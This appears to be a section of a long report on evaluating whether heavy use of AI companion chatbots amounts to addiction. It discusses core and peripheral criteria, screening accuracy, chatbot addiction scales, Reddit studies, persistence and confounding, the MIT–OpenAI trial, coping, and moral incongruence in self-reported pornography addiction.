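### Core and peripheral criteria

Much of this borrowing draws on the components model of addiction, which the psychologist Mark Griffiths set out in its best-known form in 2005. It describes every addiction in terms of six components, which are tolerance, mood modification, relapse, withdrawal, conflict and salience, meaning that the activity dominates a person's thoughts and behavior. Charlton and Danforth questioned treating these as a single scale. In studies of computer use and video games, they separated signs of addiction from signs of mere engagement. The signs of addiction, which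 researchers now call core criteria, include failed attempts to cut down and conflict with other parts of life. Peripheral criteria, such as thinking about the activity often, also describe healthy enthusiasts.

Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, tested the distinction on 2,761 Spanish adolescents with an average age of nearly 15, using the two most popular scales for problematic social media use. On both scales, a model with separate core and peripheral scores fitted the answers better than a model with one addiction score. Higher core scores were associated with more depression, anxiety and loneliness, and with lower life satisfaction and self-esteem. Higher scores for salience and tolerance, the peripheral criteria, showed the opposite pattern.

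Because the analysis included both scores at once, this result compares adolescents with similar core scores. Among them, those who were more absorbed in social media tended to feel better. We can't conclude that absorbed adolescents feel better than others overall, because the same people tend to score high on both sets of criteria, and when two measures overlap this much, a statistical model can reverse the sign of one of them. The peripheral score also rested on only two questions per scale. Some earlier studies found no link between peripheral criteria and distress, while another found that both sets were linked to stress and anxiety to a similar degree. Salience and tolerance are therefore weak evidence of harm, and they aren't evidence of wellbeing.

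Mood modification is harder to classify. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues found that the model fit their Spanish data best when they counted it as a core criterion. But the questions on both scales cover only escape from bad feelings, and depressed adolescents have more bad feelings to escape, so part of the measured link with depression comes from the questions themselves. This criterion would be especially misleading for AI companions, because comfort is a large part of why people use them.

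A scale that mixes core and peripheral criteria can make almost anything look like an addiction. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues describe a satirical study that applied the usual method to time spent with friends offline and classified 69% of participants as addicted to their friends.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the criterion it is meant to measure. According to Karhulahti and colleagues, the DSM-5's description of preoccupation covers thinking about past games, looking forward to the next one, and gaming becoming the dominant activity in daily life. Most questionnaires cover the thoughts but leave out the dominance, which is close to the ICD-11's requirement that gaming take priority over the rest of life. Daydreaming, as Ana does on the bus, doesn't come close to meeting that requirement.

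The answer options matter too. Bottel and colleagues analyzed 37,008 people who took a German online self-test about their internet use, and counted a criterion as met only if the person answered "very often". With that strict cut-off, only 3.7% met the tolerance criterion, one of the lowest rates. Loss of control was the most common, at 9.6%. Of the 3,570 people who reported it, 70% met no more than four of the nine criteria. These people chose to take the test and were not examined clinically, but the figures suggest that many people often fail to control their internet use without having most of the other signs of a disorder. That is a good reason to ask about impaired control and damage together, as the ICD-11 does.

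### What a positive screening result means

Even a fairly accurate questionnaire will mostly flag healthy people if the condition is rare. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves alone. The proportion of flagged people who really have the condition is then:

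(sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose 2% of adolescents have gaming disorder, which is at the low end of the estimates that Bottel and colleagues cite, and a questionnaire has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 1,000 adolescents, it will flag 18 of the 20 who have the disorder and 98 of the 980 who don't. Only 18 of the 116 flagged, or about 15%, have the disorder. A clinician can interview all 116 and rule out the disorder in most of them, but a survey that reports the raw result will put the rate at 11.6%, almost six times the true figure.

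The same arithmetic can mislead an evaluator who compares versions of a companion app. In the table, sensitivity stays at 90% and the other two numbers change.

| Version of the app | True rate | Specificity | Flagged per 1,000 users | Flagged users who have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 90% | 116 | 18 |
| New version doubles the true rate | 4% | 90% | 132 | 36 |
| New version only makes healthy users keener | 2% | 85% | 165 | 18 |

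In the second row, the new version has doubled the number of people with a disorder, but the number flagged rises by only 14%. In the third row, the new version has harmed nobody, but users think about their companions more and want more time with them, so a scale with peripheral criteria wrongly flags more of them as addicted. An evaluator who compared only the numbers flagged would condemn the harmless version and might overlook the harmful one. Removing the peripheral questions helps because it raises specificity. At 99% specificity, the questionnaire would flag only 28 users of the original version, 18 of whom would have the disorder.

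### Scales for chatbot addiction

Ciudad-Fernández and Billieux, who had both worked on the Spanish study, made a similar case about chatbots with von Hammerstein in *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025). The three counted at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction", all modeled on the criteria for drug use disorders. They argued that calling a behavior addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and functional impairment, and that chatbot research had not provided it. They feared that using the label without such evidence would lead to unnecessary treatment and to governments overregulating useful tools.

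By January 2026, Vasiliu could find at least seven scales for problematic chatbot use. One has six questions that closely match the six parts of the components model. Vasiliu warns of circularity, because a scale that assumes chatbot use has the structure of an addiction can't show that it does. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) found the same practice across 37 studies, with researchers adapting scales for social media, smartphones and computers. One team used seven questions from a scale for fast food addiction.

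Many of these scales also add together things that don't belong in one score. Dagnino and colleagues cite a questionnaire that includes "I often use ChatGPT involuntarily", which concerns control, and "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend", which concerns attachment. Another item is about always preferring ChatGPT for finding information, and someone might well agree with it because ChatGPT works. A lonely person who is fond of a chatbot and a student who can't stop using one for homework could get the same total.

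The prevalence figures from such scales are therefore hard to interpret. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents that classified 17% as dependent on AI at the start of a semester and 24% at the end, and a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe that found addictive patterns in 33%. If a scale correctly identified 90% of dependent users and 85% of non-dependent users, it would classify about 17% as dependent even if the true rate were only 3%. Researchers cannot check whether this happened because there is no official diagnosis to compare the answers with.

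The critics' judgment of the evidence therefore still looks right. Montag and Becker (2026) wrote in August, in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, that whether heavy reliance on AI can be an addiction remains an open question. They suggest testing whether the WHO's gaming criteria also apply to AI use, with a high bar for impairment, such as losing a job after becoming unable to work without AI. But the poor evidence of addiction doesn't show that people are in control, because scales that barely cover failed attempts to stop can't settle the question either way.

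### Reddit users who say they are addicted

Some of the people whom the scales describe poorly have written about their own experiences. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums, all by people who reported being addicted to chatbots. They sorted most of the cases into three types: immersion in fictional role-play (125 cases), emotional attachment to a companion (86), and an endless pursuit of answers to questions (13).

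Of the 197 entries that described symptoms, 55% described salience, 32% conflict with other parts of life, 23% failed attempts to cut down and 19% withdrawal. Shen and colleagues did not find tolerance in the usual sense of needing more and more time. Users more often broadened what they did, opening several conversations at once or turning to the chatbot for new kinds of support. One user kept deleting and reinstalling an app, and said that only chatting relieved the stress.

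Shen and colleagues present these accounts as a response to the "AIholic" critique, and the accounts do answer part of it. Some people say they have repeatedly tried and failed to stop using a chatbot, and that their schoolwork or relationships have suffered, so an evaluator shouldn't dismiss the possibility of addiction. But the match with the components model is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers used that model to guide their search for symptoms. Salience, the most common symptom, is also the one that fits Ana.

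Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *Frictionless Love*, collecting 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about companions. They used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions between users and chatbots, assign each chatbot a role, such as friend or coach, and identify signs of the six components. Mood modification was the most common sign. Disruption of daily life appeared in 25% of interactions with coach chatbots and 17% of those with friend chatbots. Romantic partner and soulmate chatbots were more often associated with lasting effects on the user's thoughts and routines.

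These signs fall far short of a diagnosis, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, a user sends an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and ends up blushing and distracted at work. The method counts this as two signs of addiction, mood modification and salience, though most people would call it a crush. In a small sample checked against human judgments, the model's labels for addiction signs were 80% accurate. The high figure for coaches may also arise because people whose lives are already in disorder have more reason to consult one. A model that reads a short account of the conversation could easily mistake that disorder for an effect of using the coach.

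Samples like these show what trouble looks like and how people describe it. They can't show how common it is, because people who feel fine have little reason to post about addiction, and Shen and colleagues excluded anyone who did not claim to have the problem. That exclusion also left their study without a comparison group of people who chat just as much and are content, so it can't show which signs distinguish addicted users from enthusiasts. Researchers also can't tell from a post whether its author really lost a job or failed an exam, or whether "addicted" partly expresses shame, which needs to be considered separately.

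The posts suggest that a questionnaire should ask about attempts to cut down or quit, which are more useful to measure than whether people call themselves addicted. Posters rated such attempts in 28 entries, calling them helpful in 13 but not in the other 15. All of these people called themselves addicted, but some could change their behavior when they tried.

### Questions about impaired control

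*Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025), a commentary in Psychiatric Times, compares AI companies to drug cartels but concludes that it is far too early for a chatbot-related diagnosis. It still advises clinicians to ask about chatbot use whenever a patient has new or worsening symptoms.

Vasiliu proposes four provisional signs of problematic use: loss of control, functional impairment, emotional reliance, and continuing despite known harm. All but emotional reliance are close to ICD-11 criteria. Emotional reliance, which includes using a chatbot to cope with distress, would apply to many contented companion users. Agarwal and colleagues classified 73% of the interactions they studied as involving support. Evaluators should record emotional reliance separately from any score for impaired control.

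Karhulahti and colleagues advise that questions should use concrete examples, avoid presupposing the behavior (as "How often have you...?" does), and avoid joining two statements in one. For example, one questionnaire asks gamers whether they agree that they want to play less but find it hard, and someone who has no wish to play less can't sensibly answer. The questions below follow this advice and cover starting, limiting and stopping. For a general-purpose chatbot, they should refer only to use for company, role-play or emotional support, or the answers will also include use for work and homework.

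| Question or statement | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| In the past 12 months I have decided to use the chatbot less or to stop. (Yes or no) | Whether the person has tried to change anything |
| If yes: What did you decide? (For example, no chats after midnight, or deleting the app.) | What the person intended |
| What happened over the next month? (I kept to it; I changed my mind; I went back although I still wanted to cut down.) | Whether the attempt failed or the person freely gave it up |
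| In the past week I have set myself a time to stop chatting. If yes: Did you stop at about that time? (Always, sometimes or never) | Control over the length of a session |
| There are times when I have decided not to chat, such as at work or in bed. If yes: Did you chat at those times in the past week? | Control over starting |
| In the past 12 months I have missed or given up something important because I was chatting. If yes: What was it? | Whether chatting displaces other parts of life |
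| If yes: Did you go on chatting as much afterwards? Did you want to? | Whether use continues despite harm, and against the person's wishes |

Going back once is an ordinary lapse, but going back repeatedly while still wanting to cut down is impaired control. Impaired control points to a disorder only if serious distress or damage accompanies it. Ana would answer no to the first question, and her four hours a day would not count as evidence of a disorder. Daniel, who lost a job over his role-play and has often failed to stop, would report both failed attempts and damage. Maria, who stays ten minutes longer than she means to because her companion sounds hurt, might report only that she sometimes stops later than planned. That isn't a disorder, but it may still count against the app's design.

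When comparing versions of an app, the evaluator should report failed attempts to cut down both as a share of all users and as a share of those who tried. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users try to cut down and 80 fail. After an update, only 100 try and 80 still fail. The failure rate among all users stays at 8%, but the rate among those who tried rises from 40% to 80%. The update may have made cutting down harder, or it may have satisfied the users who would have found it easy. Asking users why they did not try would help distinguish these explanations.

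Before relying on any of these questions, researchers should test them on two groups with similar hours of use: people who have sought help for their chatbot use, and contented heavy users like Ana. Clinicians who haven't seen the answers should then interview both groups. If the questions flag many of the contented users, they need rewriting, no matter how well they identify the people who sought help.

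## Establishing lasting harm and ruling out other causes

Daniel spends nine hours a day role-playing with a chatbot, has tried and failed to cut down, and has lost his job. The role-play may have caused the job loss, but if he was already severely depressed when he first opened the chatbot, depression could explain both the long hours and the job loss. An evaluator who has found impaired control and damage still has to find out how long the damage lasts and whether it would have happened without the chatbot.

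### A definition with four exclusions

In *How can we conceptualize behavioral addiction without pathologizing common behaviors* (2017), Kardefelt-Winther, Heeren and eight colleagues proposed a stricter definition of behavioral addiction because they thought their field was turning hobbies into illnesses. They warned that if this continued, people might stop taking behavioral addiction seriously, and they invited other researchers to extend the definition. *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming* quotes a version that defines an addiction as a repeated behavior that causes significant harm or distress, that the person does not reduce, and that persists over a significant period. The harm or distress must also impair the person's functioning.

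Even then, the behavior does not count as an addiction if any of the following is true:

- An underlying disorder, such as depression, explains it better.
- The harm comes from an activity the person willingly chose, as with high-level sports.
- The person is intensely involved for a long time and neglects other things, but without significant impairment or distress.
- The behavior is a way of coping.

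The exclusion for intense but harmless involvement keeps contented heavy users like Ana from being classed as addicted, but the definition already does this by requiring harm. The exclusions for underlying disorders, willing choice and coping have much larger effects, because each can rule out addiction in someone who is badly harmed.

Griffiths (2017) replied in *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities* that these three exclusions would leave very few drinkers or drug users with a diagnosis. Many people drink to cope, many have an underlying disorder, and people generally start drinking willingly. Griffiths, whose components model the group had criticized, also pointed out that one member of the group had co-written a model in which some gambling addictions develop from other disorders.

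He is right about coping and underlying disorders. Doctors don't stop treating a man for alcoholism when they learn he drinks out of grief. His objection about choice is weaker. An athlete who ruins her knees may keep choosing her sport every season, while an alcoholic who chose his first drink may have spent years trying to stop. Questions about failed attempts to cut down can distinguish them. Both sides accept that an addiction requires sustained harm, but mainly disagree about whether a particular cause or motive should rule out addiction in advance.

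### Accepting a new kind of addiction

Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues' exclusions can be applied to one person at a time. Brand, Rumpf and colleagues (2022), in *Which conditions should be considered as disorders*, asked what researchers must show before clinicians treat a whole kind of behavior as an addiction under the ICD-11's residual category. They start from the criteria for gaming disorder, including impairment, and add three requirements:

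- Clinical relevance: several studies, including some of people seeking treatment, must show that the behavior itself impairs daily life. Impairment that another disorder explains, such as a manic episode, does not count.
- Fit with theory: theories of addiction must explain the behavior best. If they don't, it may be an impulse control disorder or an obsessive-compulsive disorder instead.
- Evidence of mechanisms: studies with different methods, from different research groups, must show that the processes behind other addictions also operate here. One such process is craving set off by a reminder of the activity. A few studies with a new questionnaire are not enough.

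On these grounds, Brand and colleagues suggested that clinicians could place problematic pornography use and compulsive shopping in the residual category. They thought social network use might also belong there, but found its effects on daily functioning less well documented.

Companion use does not yet meet these requirements. The evidence of impairment consists mostly of case reports, Reddit posts and questionnaires borrowed from other addictions. Theory may be the bigger obstacle, because attachment theories may explain users' grief over a lost companion better than addiction theories do. Companion use could therefore seriously harm users without qualifying as an addiction.

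These requirements are a sensible protection against unnecessary diagnoses but a poor test for regulators, who would have to wait years for research on craving and brain activity before asking whether a particular app leaves its users worse off.

### How long the problems last

Most of the evidence on persistence comes from gaming. *The temporal stability of problematic gaming and gaming disorder* (Sun, Ho and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 studies that followed gamers, mostly adolescents, over time. Of those who met the threshold for problematic gaming, about 43–45% still met it a year later and 34–38% after two years. Problematic gaming is therefore less stable than schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, but similar to gambling disorder. So anyone who accepts gambling disorder as a real condition can't reject gaming disorder just because many people stop meeting the threshold.

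*A Cross-Lagged Study of Developmental Trajectories of Video Game Engagement* lists two-year estimates from individual studies that range from 84% to less than 1%. Estimates also depend on the diagnostic criteria. In *Which is more stable and specific*, Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 279 gamers, 120 of them patients, twice, a year apart. Diagnoses changed for 34.7% under the DSM-5 criteria and 60.4% under the ICD-11. Musetti and colleagues read these as percentages of diagnosed gamers, though the wording of the original abstract is ambiguous.

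Uncomfortably, the stricter definition seems to give the less stable diagnosis. Even loss of control, which experts consider central, changed in 55.7% of cases. This is probably because the sample included many mild cases, an explanation Musetti and colleagues take from the study itself. People with mild problems are close to the threshold, so a slightly better or worse month can move them across it.

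Geudens, Bradt and colleagues (2026), in *Gambling-like gaming, offline leisure, and help-seeking in problematic gaming among Flemish adolescents*, surveyed secondary school students in three consecutive years. Each year, between 1.5% and 1.9% of the gamers met the cut-off, but nobody who took part in all three surveys met it every time. This finding probably rests on about fifteen initial cases, because the rates were so low and only 889 students were followed from the first survey. The five-year study that Vansteene and colleagues cite also found that excessive behaviors were often transient, although excessive involvement is a looser category than a disorder.

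Questionnaire errors can make a lasting problem look temporary. In the earlier example, the questionnaire flagged 116 adolescents, 18 of whom had gaming disorder. Its sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, and we assume they stay the same when the adolescents are retested a year later. If nobody recovers or develops the disorder in that year, and the errors in the second test are unrelated to those in the first, the questionnaire will again flag about 16 of the 18 with the disorder, but only about 10 of the 98 without it. Only about 26 of the 116, or 22%, will test positive twice, even though everyone who had the disorder still has it.

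It is just as easy to make the opposite error and mistake a stable score for lasting harm. If a questionnaire flags Ana because she thinks about her saga a lot, it will probably flag her every year for as long as she enjoys writing it, even though she has no problem. To establish that harm persists, researchers have to track the harm itself, such as failed courses, lost sleep or broken friendships, and not just a total score.

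A short episode can also leave lasting damage. For example, a student who loses interest in a companion after four months of absorption may already have failed the year.

For the same reason, high turnover among affected users does not show that a product is harmless. If an app has a million users, 2% of whom are in serious trouble at any one time, and each episode lasts six months on average, about 40,000 episodes will begin every year. Most of the affected users in a follow-up study would have recovered within a year, but the app would keep producing new cases at the same rate. A regulator should therefore ask how many people become harmed each year as well as how many stay harmed.

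### Whether the gaming or the depression came first

Critics of the gaming disorder diagnosis have long suspected that problematic gaming is a symptom of something else. Ferguson and colleagues tested this idea on 3,034 adolescents in Singapore and, according to Musetti and colleagues, concluded that problematic gaming made more sense as a consequence of other disorders, particularly mood disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), than as a separate condition. On this view, young people play to relieve low mood.

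Ferguson and colleagues used a structural equation model, in which researchers draw a diagram of what might cause what and check how well the data fit it. A good fit shows that the diagram could be right, but a diagram with some of the arrows reversed may fit about as well. Studies that measure gaming and mood at several times can at least show which tends to change first.

*Bidirectional relationship between (Internet) Gaming Disorder, internalizing psychopathology, psychological distress, and well-being* is a meta-analysis of such studies, with 28,782 participants. The figures below are partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after adjusting for other factors. A value of 0 means no link, and 1 means a perfect link.

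| Earlier problem | Later problem | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming disorder | Depression | 0.077 |
| Depression | Gaming disorder | 0.068 |
| Gaming disorder | Anxiety | 0.020 (not significant) |
| Anxiety | Gaming disorder | 0.076 |
| Loneliness | Gaming disorder | 0.096 |

Depression and gaming disorder predict each other about equally well, so the data don't support a simple claim that one causes the other. Anxiety and loneliness seem to come before gaming problems, although the figure for loneliness rests on only three studies. All of these links are very weak. A correlation of 0.077 means that gaming disorder accounts for about 0.6% of the remaining differences in later depression. Even with an average this small, the effect on a few people could be large.

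ADHD needs separate attention. Hong and colleagues found that the odds of a DSM-5 gaming disorder diagnosis were 75 times as high in people with ADHD as in people without it, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 531. Their estimate for the ICD-11 diagnosis was 117 million, which shows only that the data were too sparse for the statistical model. Still, someone with untreated ADHD may struggle to stop doing many things, and an evaluator who asks only about the chatbot would attribute all of that difficulty to the chatbot.

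The best reply to Ferguson and colleagues is that a secondary problem can still do harm of its own. A student may start talking to a companion because she is depressed. If she then talks until four every morning and sleeps through her exams, the chatting has probably made her situation worse. Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues' exclusion for underlying disorders is too blunt for her case. The evaluator should instead ask whether she would be better off if she had the same depression but chatted less.

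For an individual, a clinician can often get part of the answer by checking whether the sleeplessness or missed work began before the chatting became heavy, what happened during a holiday without the app, and, if treatment relieved the depression, whether the chatting declined too. The man with five virtual lovers in Vasiliu's review was depressed before he used the chatbot, but he improved after giving them up, which suggests that the romantic chats were contributing to his problems. However, he was also seeing a psychiatrist, and one case can't separate the two influences.

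None of this excuses a company whose design makes depressed users worse, even if they were ill before they started using the product. Montag and Becker stress that no single factor, such as AI use, is enough to explain why someone develops a mental disorder, since genes, personality, stress and social support all matter. This is a good reason to avoid saying that a chatbot caused someone's depression, but one version of a chatbot could still produce more depression than another among the same kinds of people.

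### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

An experiment with chatbots comes closer to testing causation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choosing.

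The researchers measured loneliness and socializing with other people at the start and end. They also measured problematic use and emotional dependence, meaning how much participants felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they were without it. They first measured these two after a week, once participants had some experience of the chatbot.

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialized slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. Participants who used the chatbot longer each day ended up lonelier, socialized less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for initial scores.

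The study doesn't establish that long conversations made people lonelier, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Adjusting for initial loneliness accounts only for differences that existed on the first day. If a woman's partner left her in the second week, the breakup might have made her lonelier and led her to talk to ChatGPT more. In the data, she would look the same as a heavy user whom the chatbot had made lonely.

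Random assignment supports the conclusion that voice made people talk longer. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice, which is 42% more than with text. A company could easily mistake the longer use for evidence that the engaging voice was better for people.

It is harder to say whether voice was better than text. The March 2025 version of the paper reports that people assigned to voice were less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because voice itself made conversations longer. Typing for ten minutes a day was less common than speaking for ten minutes, so someone who typed that long was probably keener on the chatbot. The text users would then look worse because they were keener to begin with, not because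 they used text. A cleaner analysis would ignore time spent and compare everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text.

The results for topics have the same weakness, but they give evaluators a reason not to assume that intimate conversation always breeds dependence. Participants with personal topics, which resemble conversations with a companion, ended up slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics.

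The trial can't establish lasting harm in people like Daniel, who spends longer on role-play in a day than the average participant spent with ChatGPT in the whole month. Most participants (71.5%) had never used a companion chatbot. Those who had used one ended the trial more dependent on ChatGPT. Companions may have made them more susceptible, or susceptible people may be more likely to try companions.

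To learn what long use does, researchers would have to vary it at random. They could randomly choose half of an app's heavy users, ask them to chat half as much for three months, and then compare everyone they asked with everyone they didn't. They would have to include users who ignored the request. Otherwise they would be comparing people who were able to cut down with people who may not have been, and those groups probably differ in many other ways.

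### What companions do for loneliness

Fang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which chatbot use reduced loneliness, even over short periods. This is plausible, since a person who feels unheard may feel better after any attentive conversation. The value of such a finding depends on what the researchers compared the chatbot with.

A study that only measures people before and after they use a chatbot probably overestimates the benefit. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would have felt somewhat better a month later anyway. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, a participant who began one point lonelier than another ended, on average, only 0.88 points lonelier. Fang and colleagues note that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the next time. In a study that recruited only very lonely people, the same tendency would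 look like a benefit of the chatbot.

Surveys that compare users with non-users, such as Gallup's, err in the other direction. If lonely people are more likely to want an AI friend, a companion's users could be lonelier than the general population even if it helped every one of them.

A group without a companion solves both problems if researchers assign people to it at random. What this group does instead also matters. Montag and Becker cite a 2026 study by Li, Folk and colleagues that compared a highly supportive chatbot called Sam with a randomly chosen human peer. Texting with the peer reduced loneliness more than texting with Sam. Montag and Becker believe that a companion can't satisfy the need for company in the long run, partly because it can't offer touch.

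The result with Sam shows that a companion is a poor replacement for human contact when human contact is available, but not that the chatbot was useless or harmful. A night nurse who gets home at seven in the morning may have no one to text and would probably watch television instead. A teenager who would otherwise have called a friend loses much more by spending the same half hour with a companion. Researchers should record what participants would otherwise have been doing and report results separately for people with and without other company.

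### Coping as a symptom and as an excuse

Because so many people use companions for comfort, a strict reading of the coping exclusion would rule out nearly every case of harm. If Daniel started his role-play after a divorce, for example, it would not count as an addiction however much he lost.

In the DSM-5, by contrast, the same motive counts toward a diagnosis, since gaming to relieve a bad mood is one of its nine criteria. If Omar has moved to a new city where he knows nobody, and talks to a companion every evening because he is lonely, his motive brings him closer to a diagnosis under the DSM-5's reasoning but rules one out under Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues'. Neither approach requires checking whether the conversations are doing him good.

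The coping exclusion has a sensible purpose. If a bullied boy plays games to get through the week, taking them away leaves him with the bullying and without the relief. Musetti and colleagues describe work by Schimmenti and others arguing that disordered gaming often compensates for unmet needs or unresolved trauma. A clinician who accepts this will treat the need or the trauma and not just take away the console, but the gaming may still be making the boy's life worse.

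Researchers who study maladaptive daydreaming have already had to address this exclusion. People with this problem spend so much time in elaborate fantasies that their work and relationships suffer. It closely resembles compulsive role-play, except that no company supplies the fantasy. Sándor, Münnich and Molnár (2020), in *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale*, go through the four exclusions one by one. They accept that researchers first described the daydreaming as a way to cope with pain and loneliness, but answer that it has itself become a source of distress and isolation and does not regulate emotions effectively.

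This argument is reasonable, but Sándor and colleagues change the rule without saying so. By their own summary, the exclusion covers both helpful and maladaptive coping, so showing that the coping fails should make no difference. In effect, they ask whether the coping works instead of whether the behavior is coping. That is a better question, and evaluators of companions should adopt it openly.

Bottel and colleagues reached a compatible view from their data on internet use. They treat going online to improve one's mood as an additional clinical feature only once someone meets the required criteria. For companions, this means that using them to improve one's mood should neither count toward a diagnosis nor rule one out.

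To find out whether Omar's coping works, an evaluator would have to follow him for months and measure both his loneliness and his contact with other people.

| Loneliness after six months | Contact with people | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Same or more | The coping works, or his life improved for other reasons |
| Same | Same | The companion is a comfort that solves nothing and displaces little of importance |
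| Lower | Less | The companion is replacing people, and he feels better for now |
| Same or higher | Less | The coping is failing and may be making things worse |

The hardest case to judge is a user who feels less lonely but also has less contact with other people. This was the average result of the MIT and OpenAI trial, though the changes were small. Omar might be content with fewer people in his life, but he would depend on a single product. If the company raised its price, changed the character or closed the service, he would have fewer people to turn to than when he started. An evaluator should record this as a risk, not an injury, and check again later.

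When Omar is asked matters as much as what he is asked. Right after a chat, he will probably say he feels better, as most companion users in the Elon survey at least sometimes did, and as a drinker would after the first glass. Asking him on an ordinary afternoon, and on days when he hasn't used the app, is more informative. If he feels better only while chatting and a little worse each month at other times, the chats give him real relief but aren't helping him cope.

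To measure displacement, the evaluator needs to know how Omar's use of time changed after he started using the companion, not just whether he has hobbies. In Flanders, Geudens and colleagues found that neither the number of students' hobbies nor their confidence in their abilities in sports, music and creative activities predicted whether gaming problems would get better or worse. A diary from one week before Omar started and one week every few months afterwards would show whether the companion replaced television, sleep or dinner with colleagues. This matters because losing an hour of sleep every night would soon harm him, while watching an hour less television would not.

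Even a careful record of Omar's year can't show what would have happened without the companion. He might have made friends at work because he had been there longer, or he might have become lonelier as the winter went on. A company with many new users like him can test the companion's effect by offering it to a random half of them at once and to the rest six months later, and asking both groups the same questions. If the early group is less lonely at six months and sees other people just as often, the company will have good evidence that its product helps people cope. If the early group feels better after each chat but is lonelier overall, the company can't defend the product by saying that people were using it to cope.

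## Weighing a user's own report of addiction

Some heavy users of AI companions say they are addicted, and an evaluator has to decide how much that proves. Pornography researchers have faced this question more than most, because many people who watch pornography believe that watching it is wrong, and they may feel addicted after very little use.

### The diagnosis and its moral exclusion

Under the ICD-11, uncontrolled pornography use can qualify as compulsive sexual behavior disorder. Turner, Briken and colleagues (2022), in *The World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry guidelines on the assessment*, set out the criteria. The person must persistently fail to control intense, repetitive sexual impulses, over an extended period such as six months, and the behavior must cause marked distress or significant impairment. The failure has to show in at least one of four ways:

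- Sexual activity has become so central that the person neglects their health, interests or responsibilities.
- The person has made numerous unsuccessful efforts to control or reduce it.
- The person continues despite consequences such as repeated breakups or trouble at work.
- The person continues while getting little or no satisfaction from it.

Distress doesn't count toward the diagnosis if it comes entirely from moral disapproval of one's own sexual impulses or behavior. Turner and colleagues note that no other diagnosis has this rule, although people may feel the same conflict about other addictive behaviors. The rule excludes only this kind of distress. A man who loses his job because he can't stop watching pornography at work can still receive the diagnosis, even if he thinks pornography is sinful, because losing the job is an impairment.

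The World Health Organization classed compulsive sexual behavior disorder as an impulse control disorder out of caution. There was too little evidence that it develops and persists through the same processes as recognized addictions, as Fernandez, Kuss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effects of a 7-Day Pornography Abstinence Period on Withdrawal-Related Symptoms*. The classification leaves open whether the disorder is an addiction, and a clinician can diagnose and treat it without knowing.

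### Two routes to feeling addicted

*Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence*, by the psychologist Joshua Grubbs, Perry and colleagues, presents the best-known explanation of why people feel addicted to pornography. It describes two routes: dysregulated use, in which the person has trouble controlling what they do, and moral incongruence, in which what they do conflicts with their moral beliefs. A man who watches for ten minutes a week and considers it a grave sin may conclude that only an addict would keep doing it.

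Several studies fit the moral route. *The Relationship Between Sexual Compulsivity, Emotional and Spiritual Distress* (Hotchkiss, 2021) compared 350 religious and 114 non-religious adults who had sought an online assessment for pornography addiction. The religious group spent less time watching pornography but scored higher on sexual compulsivity. *Addiction or Transgression* (Grubbs, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that, among 2,519 people, those who were more religious used pornography less, but their use was more closely tied to calling themselves addicted.

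Studies that follow people over time are less clear. In *Moral Disapproval and Perceived Addiction to Internet Pornography* (2018), Grubbs, Wilt and colleagues followed two samples and found that feeling addicted was strongly related to moral scruples. The correlation between feeling addicted and the amount of pornography people watched was only 0.13 in one sample and 0.11 in the other, and both margins of error included zero. In a one-year study that began with 850 people, Grubbs, Kraus and colleagues found that pornography use, self-reported compulsivity and moral disapproval tended to change together. This doesn't establish which changes first, and people may come to disapprove of pornography because they find they can't stop watching it.

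The largest test found a much stronger role for the amount of use. *A global investigation of the Moral Incongruence Model of Pornography Use* (Bőthe, Michaud and colleagues, 2026) analyzed survey answers from 66,994 people in 34 countries. How often people watched had a moderate to strong association with both problematic use and feeling addicted, while religiosity had only a weak one. Each step up in use went with a larger rise in reported problems among people who thought pornography was wrong. The pattern held across countries, genders and religions. Moral conflict therefore seems to amplify reports of addiction, but those reports are still related to behavior.

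### Moral conflict alongside loss of control

*Theoretical Assumptions on Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence*, a published reply to Grubbs and colleagues, questions whether the two conditions are as distinct as their model implies. One logical reason for doubt is that people who think pornography is wrong are more likely to try to stop, so they have more chances to fail. A believer who resolves every Sunday to give it up and watches again every Thursday fails about fifty times a year, while a contented daily viewer who never tries to stop has no failed attempts to report. Failed attempts are still the best sign of impaired control, but an evaluator needs to know why the person was trying to stop.

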